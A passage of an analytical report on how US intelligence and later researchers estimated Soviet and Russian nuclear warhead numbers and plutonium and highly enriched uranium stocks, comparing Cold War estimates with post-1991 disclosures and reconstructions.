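| 4 kg | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 kg | 16,000 | 12,000 |

Even with a perfect production figure, an analyst could be wrong by a factor of two.

### Measuring a bomb from its debris

Until 1963, US analysts had good evidence of how much material some Soviet weapons contained. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris from the bomb over thousands of kilometers, and aircraft can collect particles of it on filters.

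Only part of the plutonium or uranium-235 in a bomb fissions. The rest vaporizes and falls out with the fission products. Chemists can calculate what fraction fissioned from the ratio of unfissioned plutonium or uranium-235 to fission products in a sample, so they don't need to know how much of the cloud they have collected.

Analysts also need the bomb's yield, which they can estimate from pressure waves, seismic waves and light. Complete fission of one kilogram releases about as much energy as 17.5 kilotons of TNT, so for a simple fission bomb:

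material (kilograms) = yield (kilotons) ÷ 17.5 ÷ fraction fissioned

A 40-kiloton explosion requires about 2.3 kilograms of plutonium to fission. If analysts infer from the debris that a quarter of the plutonium fissioned, they will calculate that the bomb contained about 9.1 kilograms. If the true fraction was 30 percent, it contained only 7.6 kilograms.

Real debris is harder to interpret than this. Many bombs surround the core with ordinary uranium, and some of that fissions too. Different elements also condense at different temperatures, so a particle may contain too much of one element and too little of another. Debris from thermonuclear weapons is even harder to interpret, because part of their energy comes from fusion. Chemists can partly correct for these effects because uranium-235, uranium-238 and plutonium leave somewhat different mixtures of fission products.

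Debris could also help analysts follow a design from one test series to the next. The U.S. State Department's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16* (1962) compares Soviet tests of 1961 with those of 1958. The group judged that the tests US analysts called Joe 87, Joe 89 and Joe 104, with yields of 1.6 to 2.7 megatons, were probably proof tests of devices from 1958. Two other tests looked like modest improvements on the earlier designs. Three more, with yields of 2.9 to 5.1 megatons, had left markedly different debris.

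A proof test suggests that a design is in the stockpile or on its way there, but it doesn't reveal how many copies exist. The government still withholds some of the group's technical findings, including a passage on isotopic ratios, so outsiders cannot check how precisely the group knew the contents of each device.

### After the tests moved underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended Soviet testing in the atmosphere. Cochran and colleagues count 715 Soviet nuclear tests: 204 in the atmosphere, 3 underwater and 508 underground. A well-sealed underground test traps the unfissioned plutonium and uranium in melted rock. Some radioactive gas may leak out, but analysts can't determine from it how much plutonium or uranium was in the bomb.

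Analysts could still estimate an explosion's yield from seismic waves, but the estimates were disputed. The same explosion produces a stronger signal in some rock than in others, and the Americans had calibrated their methods mostly at the US test site in Nevada. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Carter White House ordered a new method in 1977 that roughly halved the estimated yields. Heritage, a conservative think tank, was arguing that the Soviets had cheated on a limit for underground tests, so its account of the motives for the change is partisan. But if a change of method could halve the estimates, they were a poor basis for calculating kilograms of plutonium.

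The loss of debris mattered more over time. If Soviet warheads lasted only eight to ten years, every warhead in the 1986 stockpile had been built more than a decade after the last atmospheric test. Some designs may have changed little, but analysts had no direct way to confirm this. For the late Cold War, the amount of material per warhead was largely an assumption, and American warheads were the obvious basis for it.

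### The stockpile table of 1954

In its February 1954 estimate, the CIA gave two examples of what the Soviets could build with the same estimated supply of material. In the first, the Soviets used designs like those they had tested in 1951, with cores of plutonium or of plutonium and uranium-235. In the second, they used boosting, which they had tested in 1953. In boosting, a small thermonuclear reaction supplies extra neutrons, which make more of the core fission.

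| Example | End of 1953 | Mid-1955 | Mid-1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unboosted weapons**, 40 kilotons each | 180 | 390 | 800 |
| Total yield | 7.2 megatons | 15.6 megatons | 32 megatons |
| **Boosted mix:** uranium weapons, 1 megaton each | 12 | 34 | 80 |
| Plutonium weapons, 60 kilotons each | 60 | 125 | 235 |
| Plutonium weapons, 5 kilotons each | 190 | 375 | 700 |
| All weapons in the mix | 262 | 534 | 1,015 |
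| Total yield | 16.5 megatons | 43.4 megatons | 97.5 megatons |

With the same plutonium and uranium, the boosted mix would have about a quarter more weapons by mid-1957 than the unboosted stockpile, and three times the total yield. The analysts presented these as two of many possibilities, and also calculated stockpiles in which the Soviets made only large weapons or only 5-kiloton ones.

The reactor estimate roughly indicates how much plutonium the analysts assumed per weapon. Reactors totaling 1,050 megawatts, the middle of the CIA's range for 1952 and 1953, would have made about 570 kilograms in two years of 300 full-power days each. Even if the Soviets had made the same amount before 1952, the 250 plutonium weapons in the boosted mix would have averaged only about 4.5 kilograms each. The Nagasaki bomb had used 6 kilograms, so the analysts evidently did not assume that the Soviets would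 keep copying it.

The uranium weapons needed far more material. The CIA explained that the thermonuclear reactions in these designs contributed little energy directly, so nearly all of a one-megaton yield had to come from fission. Even if every atom fissioned, that would take 57 kilograms per weapon, or 4.6 tonnes for 80 of them.

Those 80 weapons account for 82 percent of the total yield in mid-1957, and their number depends on the averaged figure for uranium-235. If the Soviets had only half that much uranium-235, the total yield would fall from 97.5 to 57.5 megatons, but the number of weapons would fall only from 1,015 to 975.

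### Why the result is a ceiling

A country can easily build fewer warheads than its material allows. It may lack missiles to put them on, or it may prefer a few large weapons to many small ones. It may also keep producing material because closing a plant would put a city out of work.

If each warhead needs both plutonium and HEU, the number a country can make depends on whichever would run out first. A country with 100 tonnes of plutonium and 1,000 tonnes of HEU would have enough plutonium for 25,000 warheads at 4 kilograms each and enough HEU for 40,000 at 25 kilograms each, so it could make only 25,000. The extra HEU would allow more warheads only if designers used it to replace some of the plutonium.

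Analysts therefore also worked from the other end, by counting the missiles, submarines and aircraft that would carry the warheads.

This worked fairly well for long-range weapons. In 1986, the Pentagon's annual booklet *Soviet Military Power* projected that the Soviets would have over 12,000 deployed warheads on such weapons by 1990. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that studied nuclear arsenals, counted some 13,000 in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads*. The Soviets had to give their own figures for the START I arms treaty, and *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) lists 10,309 strategic warheads for September 1990 under the treaty's counting rules. Those rules understated the number of weapons on bombers, so the two American figures were less inflated than they look.

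Short-range weapons were much harder to count. An artillery piece, aircraft or missile launcher could deliver either nuclear or conventional weapons, and a launcher might have several reloads or no nuclear warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Nuclear Overview* gives estimates of 15,000 to 21,700 Soviet tactical warheads in 1991. The United States and Russia promised in 1991 and 1992 to cut these weapons but never agreed to exchange figures.

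Counting launchers also misses warheads that no longer have a launcher. By the estimates that De Andreis and Calogero consider most reliable, only 15,000 of the 32,000 warheads in the former Soviet Union in mid-1993 were active. The other 17,000 were in storage or waiting for disassembly.

Storage sites were more useful for showing analysts where warheads might be than for counting them. Satellite photographs show bunkers, fences and rail spurs, and the size of a bunker limits how much it can hold, but a photograph of a closed bunker can't distinguish a full one from a nearly empty one. Cochran and colleagues describe about 29 storage and production sites in the Soviet Union, most of them at locations that were still not public in 1995. They also report that some sites took in more warheads than they were designed for when the military pulled weapons out of unstable regions.

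### Mikhailov's figure of 45,000

On 26 September 1993, the New York Times reported that Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, had said the Soviet stockpile peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, a summary of that report, adds that this was 12,000 more than generally believed, which implies that the usual estimate of the peak was about 33,000. Mikhailov also said that Russia's stock of HEU was more than twice as large as most people thought.

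The CIA did not necessarily share the "generally believed" figure. The nearest official US figure came from Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's senior analyst for strategic weapons, who told a House committee in May 1992 that the former Soviet Union had 30,000 nuclear weapons, plus or minus 5,000. His estimate was for 1992, when the Soviets had already been dismantling warheads for years, so it can't be compared directly with a peak in 1986.

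A fairer comparison uses what the Russian ministry reported for 1992. Cochran and colleagues collected several statements by Mikhailov and other officials. The table assumes a peak of 45,000 warheads and ignores any built in the meantime.

| Date | Statement | Stockpile it implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 1992 | 8,000 to 10,000 warheads disassembled since 1985 | 35,000 to 37,000 |
| June 1992 | Stockpile down 20 percent from its peak | 36,000 |
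| December 1992 | Russia would have 35,000 in 2000 if dismantling stopped | 35,000 |
| May 1993 | About 13,000 warheads dismantled | 32,000 |

By these figures, the stockpile in mid-1992 was at or just above the top of the CIA's range. Gershwin's central estimate was about 6,000 warheads too low, a much smaller error than the newspaper comparison suggests. US officials apparently kept using lower figures. In September 1994 the Pentagon put the Russian stockpile at about 25,000, but continued dismantling at Mikhailov's rate of 2,000 a year would have left about 29,000.

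The CIA thought that 9,000 to 16,000 warheads were due for dismantling, including 5,000 to 12,000 tactical ones. The whole width of that range comes from the tactical weapons. Gershwin acknowledged this main weakness, calling the CIA's estimate of their number "highly uncertain".

### How far to trust Mikhailov

Mikhailov was in a good position to know, because before becoming minister he had been the deputy responsible for designing, testing and producing warheads. The figures he gave over a year and a half are also reasonably consistent, though the fall from 35,000 in December 1992 to 32,000 in May 1993 is too fast for a rate of 2,000 a year.

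He also had uranium to sell. Russia had agreed to supply the United States with 500 tonnes of HEU from warheads, and the Clinton administration was considering whether to buy more. That September, Mikhailov discussed the size of the uranium stock with a uranium trading company's market report, as *A view from the top* describes. A large arsenal made a larger sale plausible, so he had little reason to understate the number, though this doesn't mean he invented it.

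Another problem is that Mikhailov published no records. Cochran and colleagues cite a private communication about his remarks as their source for the 45,000 figure. De Andreis and Calogero qualify the figure with "reportedly" and took it from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where Norris wrote a regular column. Several publications may therefore be repeating the same few remarks.

It is also unclear what he was counting. He may have included retired warheads that the plants had not yet taken apart, while many Western estimates covered only weapons for active forces. Such a difference could explain part of the gap of 12,000.

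Other Russian figures make a peak of 45,000 look somewhat high. Russian sources told Cochran and colleagues that the Soviet Union had built about 55,000 warheads since 1949. If the 1986 stockpile was 45,000 and no warhead lasted more than ten years, the Soviets had built at least 45,000 in the previous decade and at most 10,000 in the 27 years before that. That is hard to reconcile with Mikhailov's description of steady growth. The United States built about 70,000 warheads to reach a peak of 32,500. Either Soviet warheads lasted longer than ten years, or the Soviets built more than 55,000, or the peak was lower than 45,000.

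The amount of plutonium supports the same conclusion. At 4 kilograms each, 45,000 warheads would need 180 tonnes, but Diakov's reconstruction gives only about 130 tonnes for the entire weapons program. The warheads could therefore have contained at most 2.9 kilograms each on average, which is possible if many tactical warheads used little or no plutonium. The uranium is easier to account for, because at 25 kilograms each the warheads would need 1,125 tonnes, slightly less than Podvig's total of 1,250.

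Mikhailov said in 1997 that Russia had removed nearly 400 tonnes of HEU from warheads, according to Kudrik (1997), writing for the environmental group Bellona. If the plants had dismantled 13,000 warheads by May 1993 and 2,000 a year after that, they had dismantled about 21,000 by May 1997. The average would then be about 19 kilograms of HEU per warhead, which is believable for a mixture weighted toward smaller, older weapons. Mikhailov's figures are therefore compatible, but neither independently confirms the other because he supplied both.

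Mikhailov's figure is therefore good evidence that the common estimate of 33,000 was too low, but weaker evidence that the true number was exactly 45,000. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Russia* now gives a peak of around 40,000 warheads in 1986, which would make the common estimate about 18 percent too low, compared with 27 percent if Mikhailov was right. The plutonium would have been enough for 40,000 warheads at an average of 3.25 kilograms each, which is closer to the usual figure of 4 than the average needed for 45,000.

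Outside researchers had noticed the decline before Mikhailov spoke. Norris, Cochran and colleagues (1990) wrote in a survey of nuclear forces that the Soviet stockpile appeared to have peaked and was going down. This was about four years after the date he later gave for the peak.

### Counting Russian warheads today

Estimates of the Russian arsenal still face the same difficulties. In March 2026, US Strategic Command put it at about 4,600 warheads, with 2,600 for strategic forces and up to 2,000 for shorter-range ones. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) says this was the first time in more than three decades that the US government had disclosed its figure for the whole arsenal. The paper's own estimate is about 4,400, plus 1,020 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

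Analysts estimate Russian warhead numbers mainly by counting missiles, submarines, bombers and bases, and check them against satellite images and official statements. Until Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, they could also work backward from the totals that the US and Russian governments exchanged. For shorter-range weapons, they warn that assuming a nuclear warhead for every launcher that can carry one would probably overstate the total. *Atomic Accounting* (2012), from the British defense institute RUSI, counted only the tactical warheads that available launchers could use in a war, and concluded that common estimates might be much too high.

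Others think the independent figures are too low. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank that favors stronger nuclear forces, published a monograph criticizing the estimates by Kristensen's group. Strategic Command's total is much closer to the group's than that criticism would suggest. But Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of tactical warheads after seeing the military's number, so the two totals are not fully independent.

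## What Russia disclosed and what researchers reconstructed after 1991

Since 1991, plant veterans, local historians and archivists have published a great deal about how the Soviet reactors and enrichment plants ran. But the Russian government has never published totals for the plutonium or HEU these facilities made for weapons, so researchers have had to calculate the totals from start-up dates, power levels and descriptions of machinery.

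### What the government disclosed

The first disclosure came before the Soviet Union broke up, when a Soviet delegate told the UN General Assembly on 25 October 1989 that his country "is ceasing the production of highly enriched uranium" (HEU). According to Podvig, production had already stopped in 1988, though that seems to be true only of uranium for weapons. According to *Countries*, a set of profiles by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), Russia may have gone on making HEU for naval and research reactors until the mid-2000s, and it restarted production for research and breeder reactors in 2012. The 1989 announcement gave researchers an end date for the production of HEU for weapons but no quantity.

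In a September 1993 interview described in *A view from the top*, Mikhailov confirmed that the 500 tonnes of HEU Russia was selling to the United States were 30 to 40 percent of its stockpile. That implies a stockpile of between 1,250 and 1,670 tonnes. The best earlier outside estimates were 500 to 600 tonnes. If those had been right, the sale would have left Russia with at most 100 tonnes, enough for about 4,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each.

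A total calculated from a percentage given in an interview is imprecise, since using 35 percent instead of 40 changes the total by about 180 tonnes. Later reports favored the low end of that range. The Los Angeles Times gave a total of more than 1,200 tonnes, and in 1997 Kudrik put the share for sale at 40 percent, which implies the lower total.

The sale produced firmer evidence. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia took 500 tonnes of HEU from weapons, diluted it from about 90 percent uranium-235 to about 4.4 percent, and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. It finished the dilution in 2013. A smaller program had bought and diluted another 16.8 tonnes from Russian civilian and research sites by the end of 2014. The Soviet Union therefore produced at least about 517 tonnes of HEU, or some 41 percent of Podvig's total.

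Russia disclosed less about plutonium. Three of its production reactors, two at Tomsk and one at Krasnoyarsk-26, kept running after the military stopped ordering plutonium because they also heated nearby cities. In a 1997 agreement with the United States, Russia promised not to use the reactors' new plutonium in weapons and to let US inspectors monitor it. The last of the three closed in April 2010, leaving about 15 tonnes of plutonium in storage at Krasnoyarsk-26.

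Diakov's annual figures for these reactors from 1995 onward add up to 15.2 tonnes, close to the 15-tonne figure. Neither Diakov nor IPFM cites a total from the inspections, so the 15 tonnes may also be an estimate from reactor power. The match is a strong test of his method only if the 15 tonnes were measured.

The archives were the other major source. A three-volume collection edited by Lev Ryabev contains formerly secret government papers from 1945 to 1954, and NTI notes that the state nuclear company Rosatom has put many such documents in an online library. Some of them give actual production figures. For example, Diakov cites a report that Beria sent to Stalin in March 1951, along with a proposal by Kurchatov, for the output of Reactor A, which made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948 and 19 kilograms in 1949.

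The Ryabev collection ends just as production was starting to grow rapidly. By Diakov's figures, Soviet reactors had made about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 1954, less than 1 percent of the eventual total. For the rest, he relied mostly on memoirs, plant histories and local newspapers.

### Reconstructing the uranium

Podvig estimated how much separative work the four enrichment plants did before HEU production ended, then subtracted everything that went into other products.

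| Step | Million SWU |
|---|---|
| All separative work through 1987 | 400 |
| Fuel for power reactors in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and Finland | −67 |
| Enrichment for Western Europe | −40 |
| Fuel for submarines, surface warships and icebreakers | −28.5 |
| Medium-enriched fuel for research reactors | −0.5 |
| Left for weapon-grade HEU | 264 |

At about 211 SWU per kilogram, 264 million SWU make 1,250 tonnes of 90 percent HEU.

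The first line is the hardest to establish, because it requires the capacity of every plant in every year. Podvig had to piece many of these capacities together from partial descriptions. For example, the first diffusion plant could make 0.178 kilograms a day of uranium enriched to 75 percent, or 65 kilograms a year, which takes roughly 10,000 SWU. One source put the output of the whole Verkh-Neivinsk site, after its last diffusion unit opened, at 100 times that of the first plant in 1950. Other sources described later expansions there in similarly relative terms.

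He had less information about Angarsk and the diffusion halls at Krasnoyarsk-45. He assumed their machines were similar to those at the older plants, so an error in the older plants' figures would also affect his estimates for these sites.

However, errors in the early figures hardly affect the total. In the late 1980s the four plants could do about 20 million SWU a year, far more than they had done in all of the early 1950s. Podvig considers the dates of later upgrades the main source of uncertainty, and he puts the error in the 400 million SWU total at about 5 percent, or 20 million SWU.

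The amount subtracted for power stations is much more reliable, because the reactors are listed in public statistics. The most common early type, the VVER-440, held 42 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, and operators replaced a third of it each year. By the end of 1989, the 36 reactors of this type had run for a combined 336 years at full power. They had used their 36 original cores plus 112 cores' worth of replacement fuel, or about 6,200 tonnes of uranium. Enriching it took 29 million SWU. Podvig made similar calculations for the other types and puts the error for power stations and exports together at 7 million SWU.

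Podvig knew less about naval fuel. The Soviet Union and Russia built 255 nuclear submarines with 456 reactors, and he had to assume how often the navy refueled most of them. He allows an error of about 20 percent, which is only 6 million SWU because naval fuel took a small share of the enrichment work.

Podvig treats these errors as independent, so they partly cancel:

√(20² + 7² + 6²) ≈ 22 million SWU

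He converts this to about 110 tonnes of HEU. The unknown tails assay adds an error of about 40 tonnes, and he combines the two in the same way to get his margin of ±120 tonnes.

The margin depends heavily on the assumed 5 percent error in total separative work, which is Podvig's judgment and not a measurement. Because he subtracts a third of that work, a 5 percent error in the total becomes almost 8 percent of what is left. If the error in the total were 10 percent, the margin would be about ±200 tonnes.

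Podvig's result fits Mikhailov's statement well. By 1993, reactors, weapon tests and waste had probably used up 50 to 60 tonnes of the 1,250. That left just under 1,200 tonnes, of which the 500 tonnes for sale would be about 42 percent. This agreement gives the estimate some support, though Podvig would have known Mikhailov's figure when he chose his assumptions.

### Reconstructing the plutonium

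Diakov estimated each reactor's annual plutonium output from its thermal power and how long it ran. He left out the plutonium from AI, a tritium reactor at Kyshtym, because its fuel stayed in the reactor so long that the plutonium was unsuitable for weapons.

| Site | Main reactors | Weapon-grade plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym | 4 | 30.9 tonnes |
| Tomsk | 5 | 68.3 tonnes |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | 3 | 45.7 tonnes |
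| **Total** | **12** | **144.9 tonnes** |

It is hard to establish when engineers raised each reactor's power, and by how much. A typical large reactor at Tomsk made about 392 kilograms of plutonium a year at first and 500 after its upgrade. If Diakov has the date of the upgrade wrong by one year, his figure for that reactor is off by about 108 kilograms. He assumed that the early reactors took 6 to 12 years to reach full power and the later ones 3 to 5. He estimates that the timing could change the total by 5 tonnes either way.

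If the final power levels are accurate to 5 percent, they add an error of about 6 tonnes. Some of the evidence for them is thin. The three AV reactors at Kyshtym together made almost 25 tonnes, but Diakov's source for the upgraded power of 1,200 megawatts is a 1993 article in the local newspaper.

Shutdowns are a smaller source of error. Fuel or its aluminum channels overheated or melted about 150 times, and Diakov assumed that each cleanup took 4 to 10 days, which adds an error of 0.75 tonnes. Slow start-ups add another 0.3 tonnes. He also had to allow for major overhauls. In his tables, output drops by half at one of the three AV reactors in 1966, another in 1967 and the third in 1968, and the same sequence returns in 1972 and 1981. A pattern this regular suggests that he assumed a schedule instead of finding one in plant records.

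Combining the four errors as if they were independent gives his margin of ±8 tonnes. If they all went in the same direction, the error would be about 12 tonnes.

To get from production to the present stock, Diakov subtracted 17 tonnes:

| Use or loss | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Waste from reprocessing | 5.5 tonnes |
| Losses in making warhead parts | 7.0 tonnes |
| Nuclear tests | 3.9 tonnes |
| Research assemblies | 0.5 tonnes |
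| Warheads on three sunken submarines | 0.1 tonnes |

Diakov estimated that about 128 tonnes of plutonium remained after deductions. For the largest deduction, he assumed that Soviet workshops lost about 5 percent of their plutonium, as US ones did. Podvig estimated Soviet losses of highly enriched uranium by doubling the US losses.

Diakov gives the remaining stock the same margin of ±8 tonnes as production, so he allows for no error in these losses, which is optimistic. In 1996 the US government, with full access to its own records, estimated that 3.4 tonnes of its plutonium had gone into waste. By 2010 the figure had risen to about 12.7 tonnes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Part of the increase came from reclassifying material as waste, but some sites had also badly underestimated their losses. If Soviet waste and manufacturing losses were 50 percent higher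 than Diakov assumed, the stock would be about 6 tonnes smaller.

### How independent the two reconstructions are

The two papers appeared in the same 2011 issue of *Science & Global Security*, and Podvig used Diakov's plutonium total in his calculation. The plutonium reactors burned small amounts of HEU in special fuel rods, and Podvig estimated that making 145 tonnes of plutonium consumed about 9 tonnes of HEU. Even a large error in the plutonium figure would therefore hardly change his overall HEU estimate.

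Podvig's and Diakov's papers also provide a rough check on each other. Podvig assumed that the enrichment plants made weapon uranium from about 280,000 tonnes of uranium recovered from plutonium production. Diakov's tables show about 111 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 1987. At 420 grams of plutonium per tonne of fuel, the reactors had discharged about 263,000 tonnes of uranium, or somewhat more because early fuel contained less plutonium per tonne. The two figures agree well, but this shows only that there was roughly enough uranium for Podvig's account to work.

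A bigger concern is that both authors relied on the same kind of source. Someone who helped run a plant may remember its best year more clearly than its average one, and the writer of an anniversary history has reason to emphasize how much output grew. If such sources exaggerate, both totals are too high, and the margins of error don't account for this.

Some evidence supports this approach. In the 1980s, independent researchers estimated US production from uranium purchases, enrichment work and reactor heat. The panel's 2010 report found their data broadly consistent with what the US government later declared. But the US had published far more about its program than the Soviet Union had, so this agreement supports the method more than it supports the inputs used for Russia.

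For plutonium, researchers also have the krypton-85 estimate, which does not depend on Russian memoirs and agrees with Diakov's figure. They have no similar physical measurement for HEU, only Mikhailov's percentage and the minimum that the dilution programs established.

Newer publications add little independent support. NTI takes its figure for the plutonium stock from IPFM and Diakov, and Podvig is one of the IPFM researchers who prepare the annual estimates.

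### What Russia has now

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives the latest figures, which are for the beginning of 2025. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, breaks them down further.

| Russian material | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| HEU in weapons or available for them | 672 ± 120 |
| HEU in research facilities | 6 |
| Plutonium in weapons or available for them | 88 ± 8 |
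| Plutonium from weapons that Russia promised not to reuse | 25 |
| Plutonium covered by the 1997 reactor agreement | 15 |
| Civilian plutonium | 66.1 |

Only the last line is an official Russian total. Russia reports its civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency every year, and IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) shows that the total grew by 1.2 tonnes during 2024.

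The plutonium entries add up to 194 tonnes, but the published total is 193, probably because the panel carried over the previous year's total. The panel's update also lists 116.1 tonnes of plutonium outside the weapons program, but the components add up to 106.1 tonnes.

The HEU figure is slightly higher than the 655 tonnes Podvig had expected to remain after 2013, probably because the panel now assumes that Russia has fueled its reactors since 1988 with newly made HEU instead of the old stock.

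The dilution programs removed a known amount of HEU but did not reduce the uncertainty about Soviet production, so the estimate's relative margin of error grew from 10 percent of 1,250 tonnes to 18 percent of 672 tonnes. The top and bottom of the range differ by 240 tonnes, enough for 9,600 warheads at 25 kilograms each.

### The end of the plutonium agreement

Better data looked more likely in 2000, when the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. Each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. Russia planned to burn its 34 tonnes as reactor fuel, taking 25 from its military stock and 9 from the last production reactors, but it never disposed of any.

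IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) explains that Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, largely because the United States had changed its disposal method without Russian consent. Russia withdrew in October 2025. Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025) puts the start of the agreement in 2011, but IPFM argues that it never legally took effect, because Russia never officially published the law ratifying it.

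It is unclear whether Russia is still bound by its promise not to use this plutonium for weapons. President Putin repeated the promise in the 2016 decree that suspended the agreement. The withdrawal law (translated in IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement*, 2025) cancels the agreement and its protocols without mentioning the decree. Podvig concludes in Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2025) that the promise still stands. The appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, which Podvig co-wrote, is more cautious and warns that the law may have renounced the promise.

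If the promise has lapsed, the plutonium available for Russian weapons would rise from 88 to 113 tonnes. That would make little military difference. Diakov estimated in 2011 that Russia needed only about 25 tonnes to support an arsenal of 4,600 warheads.

The loss for researchers is also limited, because even an exact count of the 34 tonnes would not have shown how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made. But other sources of information are disappearing too. The 1997 reactor agreement apparently remained in force at the start of 2025, though IPFM thinks US inspections are unlikely now. The New START treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

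Physical evidence at the old reactors could still settle much of the plutonium question. Neutrons slowly change trace elements in a reactor's graphite, so graphite samples can show how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. The panel's 2010 report proposed such tests for the American reactors at Hanford. In Russia, engineers are sealing the reactors in place by filling the shafts with concrete and clay, leaving the graphite inside. They finished the first one, at Tomsk, in 2015, and NTI reports that they planned to complete the work by 2030. Taking samples from a sealed reactor would be much harder.

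## How far off the estimates were

US estimates of how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) the Soviet Union had already made were usually within about a third of the later reconstructions. Forecasts were less accurate, with some too high and others too low.

Few official tonnage estimates are public. The fullest set comes from NIE 11-2-71, a 1971 National Intelligence Estimate reprinted in BACM Research's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident Documents*. NIE 11-2-71 gives low, middle and high figures for every year from 1966 to 1976. Earlier evidence comes from the 1954 reactor power figures and the 1961 HEU figures. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the estimate was too high.

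| Quantity | Estimate made in | US figure (range) | Reconstruction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power, 1952–53 | 1954 | 1,050 MW (900–1,200) | 1,120 MW (930–1,230) | 0.94 |
| Reactor power, 1957 | 1954, forecast | 2,250 MW (2,100–2,400) | 3,250 MW (2,800–3,700) | 0.69 |
| Plutonium equivalent, mid-1966 | 1971 | 29 t (24–34) | 23 ± 5 t | 1.3 |
| Plutonium equivalent, mid-1971 | 1971 | 55 t (48–62) | 43 ± 5 t | 1.3 |
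| Plutonium equivalent, mid-1976 | 1971, forecast | 85 t (74–96) | 65 ± 6 t | 1.3 |
| HEU, mid-1961 | 1961 | 76 t (no range known) | 66 ± 19 t | 1.15 |
| HEU, mid-1966 | 1961, forecast | 285 t (no range known) | 192 ± 34 t | 1.5 |
| HEU, mid-1966 | 1971 | 210 t (140–300) | 192 ± 34 t | 1.1 |
| HEU, mid-1971 | 1971 | 360 t (240–550) | 427 ± 60 t | 0.84 |
| HEU, mid-1976 | 1971, forecast | 510 t (340–800) | 783 ± 80 t | 0.65 |
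| All HEU for weapons | Before 1993, outside researchers | 500–600 t | 1,250 ± 120 t | 0.40–0.48 |

Only the reconstruction in the last row is a published total. The others are new calculations based on the reactor and plant histories that Diakov and Podvig compiled, so their margins are rough.

### Reactor power in the 1950s

The most accurate figure is also the oldest, the CIA's 1954 estimate of 900 to 1,200 megawatts for early 1952 to the end of 1953. Diakov's start dates and power levels allow a reactor-by-reactor check, in megawatts:

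| Reactor | Started | Early 1952 | End of 1953 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 1948 | 180 | 180 | 600 |
| AV-1 | April 1950 | 300 | 300 | 450–600 |
| AV-2 | April 1951 | 300 | 300 | 450–600 |
| AV-3 | September 1952 | – | 300 | 450–600 |
| OK-180 (heavy water) | October 1951 | 100 | 100 | 100–233 |
| AI (tritium) | December 1951 | 50 | 50 | 50–100 |
| I-1 (Tomsk) | November 1955 | – | – | 400–650 |
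| OK-190 (heavy water) | December 1955 | – | – | 300 |
| **Total** | | **930** | **1,230** | **2,800–3,700** |

The reconstructed power rose from 930 to 1,230 megawatts over the two years, almost exactly the CIA's range. Without the heavy-water and tritium reactors, it rose from 780 to 1,080 megawatts, which still fits fairly well. The middle of the CIA's range corresponds to about 570 kilograms of plutonium over the two years, close to the total of 626 kilograms from Diakov's figures.

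Later information did not always improve the estimate. In 1956, analysts heard about a power level of 700 or 800 megawatts, which the reactors had probably passed by early 1952.

The early reconstruction may also be unreliable. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* calculated from the strontium-90 in the Kyshtym plant's waste discharges that the plant recovered about 100 kilograms of plutonium through 1951. Diakov, who had Soviet government papers, puts reactor output at 315 kilograms by then. Some of that plutonium was still in fuel awaiting reprocessing, and some was lost, but this probably explains only part of the difference. The 1954 estimate would have looked much too high compared with the strontium figure.

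For 1957, the CIA forecast 2,100 to 2,400 megawatts of reactor power. The reconstructed range for that year is wide because Diakov's evidence is not quite consistent. He writes that the AV reactors reached 600 megawatts only in 1963, but his tables show them making plutonium at a 600-megawatt rate several years earlier. I-1 had a design power of 400 megawatts, but it would have needed about 650 megawatts to make the 170 kilograms of plutonium a year that he lists for it.

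Even the low end of the reconstructed range is above the high end of the CIA's forecast. At least half of the growth came from running existing reactors harder, which was difficult to see from outside. The analysts did warn that their figure was not meant as the maximum the Soviets could achieve.

### Plutonium in 1971

By 1971 the analysts had much more evidence about plutonium, but their estimate was less accurate than the one for 1952–53. They put cumulative production by mid-year at 48 to 62 tonnes of plutonium equivalent, with a best estimate of 55. They called their method "reasonably direct" and said they had confidence in the results.

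Diakov's tables give about 41 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium at that date. This figure isn't directly comparable with the estimate, because plutonium equivalent also includes tritium. The tritium reactors could have made about 2 tonnes of plutonium instead, based on their power and years of operation. Tritium from AV-3's early years adds the equivalent of about 0.4 tonnes of plutonium. The reconstructed total is therefore about 43 tonnes, which makes the best estimate about 27 percent too high.

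The analysts assumed that tritium made up 10 percent of output from 1955 onward, which they thought was about the most that graphite reactors fueled with natural uranium could produce. Subtracting the tritium gives a similar result: about 50 tonnes of plutonium, 21 percent more than Diakov's figure of 41 tonnes.

The annual estimates were also too high, which a single old mistake in the cumulative total would not explain. For the year ending in mid-1970, the analysts estimated 5.5 tonnes of plutonium equivalent, compared with about 4.3 in the reconstruction.

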